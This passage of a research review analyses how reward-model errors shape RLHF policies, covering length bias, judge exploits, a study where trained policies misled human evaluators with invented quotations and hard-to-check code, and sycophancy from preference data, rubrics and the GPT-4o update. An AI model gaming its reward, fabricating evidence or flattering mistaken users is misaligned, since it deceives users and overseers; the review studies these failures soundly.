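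Unplanned errors can have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted empty phrases that introduce an argument. After a policy was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Chance determined which runs collapsed, so a rare exploit can ruin one run without harming another. Other false positives did little harm. In one experiment, incomplete tests for programs raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, because the policy did not learn to produce more of the incorrect programs that passed the tests.

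### From checked answers to human preferences

Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time training returned to a problem, so the errors could average out while the policy learned. A reward model's errors persist throughout policy training, even those that came from random label noise. In this respect a reward model is more like a faulty judge or a wrong answer key than a checker with random flips, so these results don't mean that RLHF can tolerate a reward model that is wrong 40% of the time.

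A reward model's scores also have no natural upper limit. A correct answer in mathematics earns 1 however long it is, but a reward model that favours length can keep raising the score as the answer gets longer.

The importance of the starting policy does carry over, so the same reward model can suit one policy and harm another. If a policy already gives good answers fairly often, a weak signal is enough to make them more frequent. A policy that often makes a particular mistake is at greater risk if the reward model overrates that mistake.

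Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on prompts from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences on open-ended questions, using reward models that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate. They then had GPT-4o and people compare the resulting policies on 200 prompts. GPT-4o preferred the policy trained with the 85% model over the one trained with the 75% model by a net of only 4% of comparisons, and over the one trained with the 65% model by a net of about 25%.

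A 4% lead on 200 prompts is eight prompts, which could be chance. The larger gap is less likely to be chance, but accuracy may not be its only cause. The 65% model also gave more similar scores to different responses, with a variance of 0.067 compared with 0.194 for the 85% model. Lv and colleagues could not separate the effect of accuracy from that of variance.

### Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

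The policy gradient depends on how far apart the responses' scores are, which a reward model's accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose a policy gives a good and a bad response equally often. A reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 ranks them correctly, but the good response's logit grows at a rate of 0.5 · 0.01 = 0.005, which is the response's probability times its score's lead over the average. If another reward model scores them 1 and 0, the rate is 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25, or 50 times as fast. The second model could rank many other pairs wrongly and still train this policy faster.

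Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that when a reward model gives a policy's responses scores with low variance, the training objective is nearly flat and progress is slow, even if the ranking is perfect. The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that accurately distinguishes polite answers from rude ones will give nearly equal scores to the answers of a policy that is always polite, so the policy will learn little from it.

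When the scores differ only slightly, developers can enlarge the differences by multiplying all the scores by a constant, and GRPO rescales the scores for each prompt automatically. This solves the problem if the differences are correct. But where the reward model can barely tell the responses apart, the differences may be mostly error, and rescaling enlarges the error as well.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, found that moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than the most accurate ones. They link this to steadier training, based on how the KL divergence changed. However, they scored the language models with other reward models, chosen for their accuracy on each task. The result would be more convincing with human judges, since two reward models can share a mistake.

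Their finding doesn't mean that inaccuracy itself is desirable. A less accurate reward model may separate the policy's responses more widely, or its mistakes may fall on responses the policy rarely gives. Ordinary benchmarks don't detect either possibility because they test reward models on a fixed set of responses, usually from other language models. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the public test, predicted RLHF results much less well than accuracy on examples from the training prompts.

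## Longer, better-formatted and more persuasive wrong answers

A reward model does the most damage when it overrates something the policy can easily produce, and almost any policy can write a longer answer. Researchers have also traced length bias more completely than any other, from the choices in the preference data to the trained policy's answers.

### How a slight preference for length grows

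*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tracked response length through RLHF on three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to general questions. Stack ranks answers to technical questions by their votes on Stack Exchange. RLCD contains pairs of dialogue responses that a language model wrote from prompts designed to make one response worse than the other.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
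|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and learned reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before PPO, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Singhal and colleagues calculated the last row by sorting responses into bands of 20 tokens and measuring how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain came from higher scores for answers of the same length. This estimate is rough because few of the trained policy's answers were as short as the original ones. A stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, raised the share to 15%.

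The preference in the data was slight by comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, winning 55.7% of comparisons corresponds to a reward lead of only 0.23. But Singhal and colleagues trained with a beta of 0.04. If the reference policy gives two responses equally often, the exact solution at that beta gives the response with this lead in 99.7% of the cases where it gives either one. PPO may stop well short of the exact solution, but it pushes the policy in the same direction.

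The reward models also seem to have relied on length more than the data justified. They gave the two responses in most training pairs nearly equal scores, even after several passes over the data. When the scores differed widely, the longer response usually scored higher, including in most of the pairs the models got badly wrong. One likely reason is that length is easy to detect in every pair, while annotators judge other qualities less consistently.

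A longer answer may contain more useful information, so a preference for length is not always an error. Singhal and colleagues trained policies only to approach a target length, to see what the learned rewards added. Language model judges preferred these policies to the original ones in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. For policies trained on the learned rewards, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

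The judges may favour length, but that can't explain everything. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses from the original policy gave longer answers than training on length did (141 tokens compared with 118), but the longer answers won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

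They also removed training pairs until longer and shorter responses won about equally often. On WebGPT this eliminated the reward model's correlation with length, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, so it had learned little besides length. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed. The best result was on Stack, where answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257 and won 57% of comparisons against answers from standard training.

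### Length bias in newer reward models

Developers have since selected training data to discourage padding, and some reward models now make the opposite mistake. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older one, OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model. For many school mathematics problems, they compared an incorrect solution with a concise correct one, then with a padded version of the same correct solution. The padded versions averaged 477 words and the concise ones 171.

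The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution higher, before and after the correction described below. A model without length bias would be equally accurate on concise and padded solutions.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Padded, before | Concise, after | Padded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
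| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, and it chose the padded ones because they were long. The four newer models could recognize correct solutions but often rejected them once they were padded. A reward model should not prefer a wrong solution because the right one is wordy, although padding does make a simple solution worse, and the language model that rewrote the solutions may have introduced mistakes.

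The newer models penalize length only on some tasks. On RewardBench 2, which covers many kinds of request, their scores rose with length (correlations between 0.27 and 0.47), though some of that may reflect better answers. A single penalty per word would not fix a reward model that favours length on one kind of task and penalizes it on another.

### Removing a bias from the internal representation

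Fein and colleagues tried to correct the reward models without retraining them. Just before a reward model computes its score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, h. They averaged h over the padded correct solutions, subtracted its average over the concise ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that points from concise solutions towards padded ones. They then removed the part of h that lies along p from every response:

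h′ = h − (p · h) p

Here p · h measures how far h extends in the direction p. Suppose h has only two numbers, one that rises with length and one that rises with correctness, and the score is their sum. A long wrong answer at (6, 1) scores 7, and a short right answer at (2, 3) scores 5. Setting the first number to zero leaves scores of 1 and 3, so the right answer now scores higher. In a real reward model, p may also carry information about quality, which the subtraction removes too.

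The correction narrowed the gap between concise and padded solutions for all five models, although the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B could be due to chance. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The correction had little practical benefit for the newer models. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, the correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four models changed by at most 0.2 points. Those four models' scores for competing solutions to the same problem had hardly depended on length before the correction. Fein and colleagues trained no policies, so their results don't show whether the correction would still work under stronger optimization.

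The method also reduced a bias against expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer made the reward models 22.6 percentage points less likely, on average, to score it above a wrong one. The method nearly eliminated this penalty, but it also weakened a reasonable preference for direct answers. On mathematics problems where Skywork-Llama-8B identified the right answer, the share of cases in which it scored the direct version above the doubtful one fell from 100% to 60%.

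Another test attached a confidence label (low, medium or high) to each answer and measured how well the label with the highest reward correlated with correctness. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, probably because those directions carried useful information in the second model. Removing only half their contribution avoided that loss.

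The correction also had uneven results for position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in a list of options. On multiple-choice questions, it clearly helped three models and did little for the other two.

### Biases that one direction does not capture

Agreement with the user was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues took questions that reward models could answer and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

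Removing an agreement direction made models less likely to accept wrong suggestions in 17 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. But in all 17, it caused a larger drop in how often models that had been wrong accepted a correct suggestion. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, acceptance of wrong suggestions fell from 50% to 36%, while acceptance of correct ones fell from 83% to 37%. The direction seems to represent agreement whether or not the user is right. A linear classifier given the models' internal representations also had difficulty separating agreement with correct suggestions from agreement with wrong ones.

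Fein and colleagues found a similar problem with style. For each of ten language models, they measured how typical a response was of that model's writing compared with the other nine. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. Across all ten language models, the average size of the correlation was only about 0.1, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in how the rewards rank responses. Some of the correlation may reflect quality, if better answers resemble a particular model's writing.

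The study did not measure lists, headings and bold type separately from other parts of a model's style, so it can't show how much formatting contributes. Fein and colleagues expect that removing one direction would not work for style, because style depends on the prompt and overlaps with content. Correcting one bias can also shift optimization towards another.

### Wrong answers that convince people

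A careful reader can notice that an answer is padded. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a more serious case, in which people also found the trained policy's wrong answers more convincing.

Their first task used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The policy chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, who had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Reading a passage that long takes roughly 15 minutes at a normal pace, so the evaluators had to rely partly on the argument. The second task used programming problems from the APPS dataset. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

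For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one policy with a reward model fitted to human judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model fitted to users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests, not the output of a learned reward model. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

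| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialized reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators' overall approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, although the answers were hardly more accurate. With the specialized reward model, evaluators judged the answers less accurately than chance.

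The trained reading policy supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. In one case, it made up quotations with economic figures about open-access journals, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. The trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to follow. One of its programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original policy's program.

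Evaluators spent about as long on the original policies' answers as on the trained policies', but 71% to 90% of them, depending on the experiment, made more errors on the latter. Carelessness therefore doesn't explain the results. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

### Doubts about the reading experiment

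In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that neither reward model saw the passage. Each received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, so neither could reliably reward the right answer. The code also cut the policy's copy of the passage to about 482 tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88% of examples then lacked the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

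They then repeated training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer policy, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking in the original experiment entirely to the missing text, but their results don't fully support this. When they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall, so by their definition there was no reward hacking. The choice of model or the added reasoning must have mattered too. Their definition would miss a policy that became more persuasive without becoming less accurate. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the experiment with the specialized reward model.

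In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues reply that many developers cut long texts to save computation, and that withholding the passage from the reward model was meant to imitate people who lack time to check a long source. This is a reasonable case to study, but the original paper did not mention either restriction. The evaluators did approve more wrong answers, but the reading experiment is weak evidence that RLHF has this effect when the policy and reward model can see the relevant text.

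The programming result is less vulnerable to this criticism. The code cut off about a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The reward in that experiment did reflect correctness, but only as measured by two easy tests.

### Why more annotators do not remove a shared error

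Suppose each annotator's rating of an answer equals its true quality, plus an error b that all annotators share, plus a personal error with variance s² that is independent of everyone else's. The average of n ratings then has an expected squared error of

b² + s²/n

With b at 0.5 and s at 2, the expected squared error is 4.25 with one annotator and 0.29 with a hundred. No number of annotators can bring it below 0.25, because averaging reduces only the personal errors.

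Majority voting can make matters worse. If each evaluator independently had the same chance of approving any wrong answer, then at the 41% rate before training with the specialized reward model, a majority of 101 evaluators would approve about 3% of wrong answers. At the 65% rate after training, a majority of three would approve 72%, and a majority of 101 would approve 99.9%.

In practice, some wrong answers may fool nearly everyone, and extra votes would not correct those labels. They would help only when an answer fools a few people. Stack's labels already pool the votes of many readers, yet the longer answer still won more often than on WebGPT. This may be partly because longer technical answers contain useful detail, but pooling votes did not remove the preference for length.

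## Sycophancy: from annotators' preferences to the model's behaviour

An annotator who believes that unused muscle turns into fat will probably prefer an answer that confirms it, and asking more annotators with the same belief won't correct the label. Preferences like this are the usual explanation for sycophancy in language models. The explanation requires that annotators favour agreement even when the user is wrong, and that training on their preferences makes the model often agree with users who are wrong. Researchers understand the effect of training fairly well, but the evidence about annotators is mixed.

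### Whether annotators prefer agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF. They described the responses by features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts people's choices from a weighted sum of the features. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, almost as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (about 72%). Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Annotators also chose truthful responses more often.

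The regression estimates the effect of agreement when the other features are equal, for instance between two equally truthful responses. It doesn't directly show which response annotators choose when the truthful answer contradicts the user. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Sharma and colleagues also found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

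Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, studied social sycophancy, which extends beyond factual claims and includes protecting the user's self-image. The 11 models they tested did this 45 percentage points more than people did, on average. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models affirmed whichever side the user took. In four preference datasets, the preferred responses were socially sycophantic slightly more often than the rejected ones.

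Agreement is often the right response, so a preference for it is not necessarily an error. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made a claim. A language model judged whether the claim was valid and rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On a sample of 299 responses, the model's judgement of whether the agreement was inappropriate matched the majority judgement of three human labellers 92% of the time.

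The margin in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

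Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak, partly because ties are common. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. But a weak preference in the data doesn't necessarily have a small effect on the policy. The preferences for length that Singhal and colleagues studied were similarly slight, yet RLHF lengthened answers considerably. A reward model may learn less from a preference for agreement, because agreement is harder to detect than length.

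The margins also depend on whether the user was right.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

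In HH-RLHF, annotators' preference for agreement is strong when the user's claim is valid and much weaker when the user makes an invalid moral claim. In Chatbot Arena, the margin in favour of agreement is largest for invalid moral claims. Annotators for Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable response when the moral claim was invalid. Some of these margins may be based on little more than 100 comparisons. With so few, chance alone typically moves a margin by 5 to 7 points, so readers can't reliably tell from a margin near zero which response annotators preferred.

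The datasets also differ in who judged the responses and why, and their results do not show a uniform human preference for flattery. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for the answer they like. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF chose the more helpful response as if the request were their own. Community Alignment has annotators from five countries and aims to capture diverse values. As the stakes rose from low to high, the margin grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

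### Learning to agree from good labels

The findings of Sharma and colleagues are compatible with those of Bhattacharjee and colleagues. When two responses are equally truthful, annotators can favour the one that agrees with the user, as the regression indicates, and still reward agreement mostly when the user is right. But the Meta results weaken the claim that annotators generally want models to confirm their mistakes.

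Preference data could cause sycophancy even if the labels contain no bias towards agreement. Suppose the user is right in 80% of comparisons, and annotators prefer the correct response 73% of the time, whether or not it agrees with the user. The agreeing response then wins 64% of comparisons overall. A reward model that can't distinguish right users from wrong ones can learn only this overall rate, which corresponds to a reward lead of 0.57 for agreement, even when the user is wrong.

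This would be a generalization error, a possibility Bhattacharjee and colleagues also raise. Experiments by Fein and colleagues make it plausible, since the agreement direction they found inside reward models seemed to represent agreement with users whether they were right or wrong. Adding more comparisons would then help only if the user were wrong in them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking the balance between comparisons with right and wrong users in preference data before training. They analysed the labels but trained no reward models on them, so it remains unknown how much sycophancy these datasets produce.

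### How optimization amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens once a reward model favours agreement. For a prompt that contains a false belief, let A be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The average of A is then the share of agreeing responses. They prove that, under the optimal policy,

change in the share of agreeing responses = Cov(A, exp(r / β)) / Z

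The covariance is taken over the reference policy's responses, r is the proxy reward, and Z is the average of exp(r / β) over the same responses.

The proof starts from the closed-form solution for the optimal policy, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(r / β) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(r / β). The new share of agreeing responses is therefore the average of A · exp(r / β), divided by Z. The old share is the average of A, which can be written as the average of A times Z, divided by Z. Subtracting the old share from the new gives the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which is the covariance of A and exp(r / β), divided by Z.

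Suppose the reference policy agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, and every agreeing response scores one point higher than every correction. With beta at 1, exp(r / β) is 2.72 for agreeing responses if corrections score 0, and 1 for corrections. Then

Z = 0.3 · 2.72 + 0.7 · 1 = 1.52

Cov = 0.3 · 0.7 · (2.72 − 1) = 0.36

The share of agreeing responses rises from 30% to 54%. It rises to 76% with beta at 0.5 and to more than 99.9% with beta at 0.1.

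The formula also shows that if the reference policy never agreed with the mistaken user, the covariance would be zero and training could not make it start agreeing. Shapira and colleagues infer that amplification effectively disappears when the reference policy assigns high probability to the right answer. This is true under weak optimization but not in general. If the reference policy agrees 1% of the time, the same one-point lead raises agreement to only 3% with beta at 1, but to 99.6% with beta at 0.1.

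RLHF therefore needs some existing sycophancy to amplify, and researchers disagree about how much models have before RLHF. Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in pretrained models, but *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* notes that the result did not replicate on OpenAI's base models. Even if a base model rarely agrees with mistaken users, training it to imitate human-written answers before RLHF could make it agree with them more often.

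When rewards vary among agreeing responses and among corrections, their averages no longer determine whether optimization increases agreement. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth, an unusually good explanation, scores 3. Corrections then average only 0.3. From a starting share of 30%, agreement rises to 34% with beta at 2, but falls to 29% with beta at 1 and to 7% with beta at 0.5, because stronger optimization shifts more probability to the excellent corrections. If the exceptional scores went to agreeing responses, strong optimization would increase sycophancy instead. The spread of rewards matters here for the same reason as in the proof by Gans.

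For best-of-N, the corresponding formula is

change in the share of agreeing responses = N · Cov(A, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than the given one. Best-of-N uses only the ranking, so a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 10. If every agreeing response outscored every correction, drawing four responses would be enough to raise agreement from 30% to 76%.

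### From annotators' choices to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues then ask which choices by annotators make a reward model favour agreement. They consider only mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing response and one correction, because comparing two agreeing responses reveals nothing about whether agreement beats correction. If P is the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing response in a mixed pair, their bias statistic is the average over all such pairs of

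ln(P / (1 − P))

Each pair's weight is proportional to how often the reference policy produces its responses. If annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, this statistic equals the average reward of agreeing responses minus the average reward of corrections. Under weak optimization, sycophancy increases if the statistic is positive and decreases if it is negative.

The statistic can be negative even when agreeing responses win most comparisons. Suppose that, of every ten agreeing responses, annotators prefer nine to any correction 60% of the time and the tenth only 1% of the time, perhaps because it grovels. Agreeing responses then win 54% of the mixed pairs. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the nine and −4.60 for the tenth, so the average is about −0.09.

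Very weak optimization would therefore reduce agreement slightly. At any beta below about 10, the policy can shift probability from the tenth response to the other nine, so agreement rises. The sign of the statistic is therefore an incomplete guide to how agreement changes at the optimization strengths used in practice.

Real choices never follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the statistic can have the wrong sign. Shapira and colleagues construct an example in which the statistic is +0.32 even though the fitted reward model scores agreeing responses slightly lower on average. They also prove that a positive statistic is reliable if it is large enough compared with the model's average error on mixed pairs.

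This theory assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to learn from them, so chance errors in individual labels don't affect the result. Sycophancy still increases in the theory because of a systematic preference for agreement, so random noise isn't needed to explain it.

Random flips can't create the preference either, but they can change which existing preferences outweigh the others. In the example with ten agreeing responses, flipping 10% of labels changes the statistic from −0.09 to +0.08, because noise shrinks the strong dislike of the tenth response much more than the mild liking for the other nine. This can happen only if annotators really do prefer some agreeing responses to corrections.

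Annotators might prefer agreement because it sounds more supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared beliefs matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, so independent annotators should produce less sycophantic reward models. Chatbot Arena's large margin in favour of agreeing with invalid moral claims fits this conjecture, since its users judge answers to their own prompts. But the datasets differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test it.

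### The tilt in real reward models

To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took questions from factual tests and added a user's opinion. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure," and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections, then scored them with public reward models.

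The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. So the reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but RLHF should still make the policy more sycophantic on a large minority of them. Whether sycophancy rises overall depends on the size of the score gaps and on how often the reference policy agrees, which a count of prompts doesn't measure.

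The measurement has weaknesses. One instruction told the language model to support the user's view, and the other told it to put factual accuracy first, so the two sets of responses probably differed in tone as well as in agreement with the user. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style, and they did not control for response length. Some prompts also contained no real mistake to correct, such as one that asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue.

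They then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimization. They divided the prompts by whether the reward model favoured agreement or correction, and applied best-of-N to responses from a different language model. As predicted, sycophancy rose with N where the reward model favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction.

Part of this result is unavoidable, because the same reward model both measured the gap and picked the winning responses. The result is still informative because the gap carried over from responses written under special instructions to another model's ordinary responses. That model was also more sycophantic after PPO training, but this comparison covers only one pair of models and doesn't isolate the reward as the cause.

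### A penalty on agreement

If the reward gap causes the increase, subtracting the right amount from the reward of agreeing responses should prevent it. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy that stays closest to the ordinary RLHF policy, measured by KL divergence, while agreeing with false beliefs no more often than the reference policy does. They prove that there is exactly one such policy, and that ordinary RLHF produces it if the reward on prompts with false beliefs becomes

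r(x, y) − λ · A

where

λ = β · ln(average of exp(r / β) among agreeing responses / average of exp(r / β) among corrections)

or zero if this is negative.

In the example with a one-point lead, λ is 1 at every beta, so the penalty cancels the lead and agreement stays at 30%. If rewards vary within each group, λ changes with beta, and no single penalty works at every strength of optimization. The penalty doesn't change the ranking among agreeing responses or among corrections, so training can still improve the policy in other respects. But the penalty can't remove the sycophancy that the reference policy already had.

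Using the penalty in practice requires a detector for agreement. Agreement can be implicit, as when a response mentions only the evidence on the user's side, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses. Developers would also need to know which beliefs are false, because applying the penalty to every prompt would discourage agreement with users who are right. Fein and colleagues observed the same side effect when they removed the agreement direction.

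Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs. They cite work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. But they have not trained a policy with their own penalty, so its main claimed benefit, reducing sycophancy with the least damage to everything else RLHF teaches, remains theoretical.

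### Sycophancy from a judge's instructions

A reward can favour agreement even when it isn't based on human comparisons. Developers increasingly have a language model score responses according to a rubric, a written list of criteria, and a rubric for a desirable quality can accidentally reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

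They chose 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy and obtained two rubrics for each, one emphasizing the value and one emphasizing its opposite. They then trained Llama 3.2 3B for 1,000 steps with GRPO against each of the 40 rubrics and tested the resulting policies on 3,328 messages. A separate grader checked whether each response endorsed something it should have challenged.

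Policies trained on the emphasized values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposites, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. The rate was higher with the emphasized value than with its opposite for all 20 values, and the gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The gap also grew during training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, as one would expect if optimization amplifies a bias in the reward.

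The effect is small compared with the 37.89% rate under a neutral judge, so most of this model's inappropriate agreement had other causes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values to show the effect. For 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment is good evidence that a rubric can cause sycophancy, but it doesn't estimate how often rubrics do so in practice. In the same study, giving a model a profile of the user at deployment increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points without any change to the reward.

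A judge explicitly instructed against sycophancy may still reward it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models discourages sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned this constitution into a rubric of 329 items, each describing one behaviour, and used 89 of them in their experiments. Three language models ranked responses according to the constitution and also scored them on each item. For each model, the researchers then calculated the item weights that best predicted its rankings.

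The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Gemma's rankings therefore favoured sycophantic responses when the other scored behaviours were equal, despite the text it was supposed to follow. Developers can read this weight and change it, whereas an ordinary reward model fitted to the same rankings could have learned the preference without anyone noticing.

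Gaebler and colleagues penalized sycophancy during training, then asked three models to rate a piece of writing on a five-point scale, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. A model that ignores the user's opinion should give the same rating both times. The penalty substantially reduced the difference between the ratings for all three models. Training used poems and mathematical solutions, and the improvement carried over to written arguments.

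Their sycophancy score measures whether the user's opinion changed the model's judgement, by comparing a response with fresh responses to the same prompt without that opinion. Unlike the penalty from Shapira and colleagues, the score does not require deciding whether the user is right. It would be less suitable when the user's statement contains real evidence, since a good answer should then change.

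This is the closest available test of an agreement penalty in training, but the optimization was mild. Gaebler and colleagues picked the highest-scoring response from a fixed set for each prompt and trained the model to imitate it. A policy that generates its own responses during reinforcement learning would have more chances to produce flattering answers that the judge doesn't flag as sycophantic.

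### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

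OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail about the training. The update combined several changes, including ways to use memory, newer data and user feedback. One change was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

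OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it said that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, and that the combined changes had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

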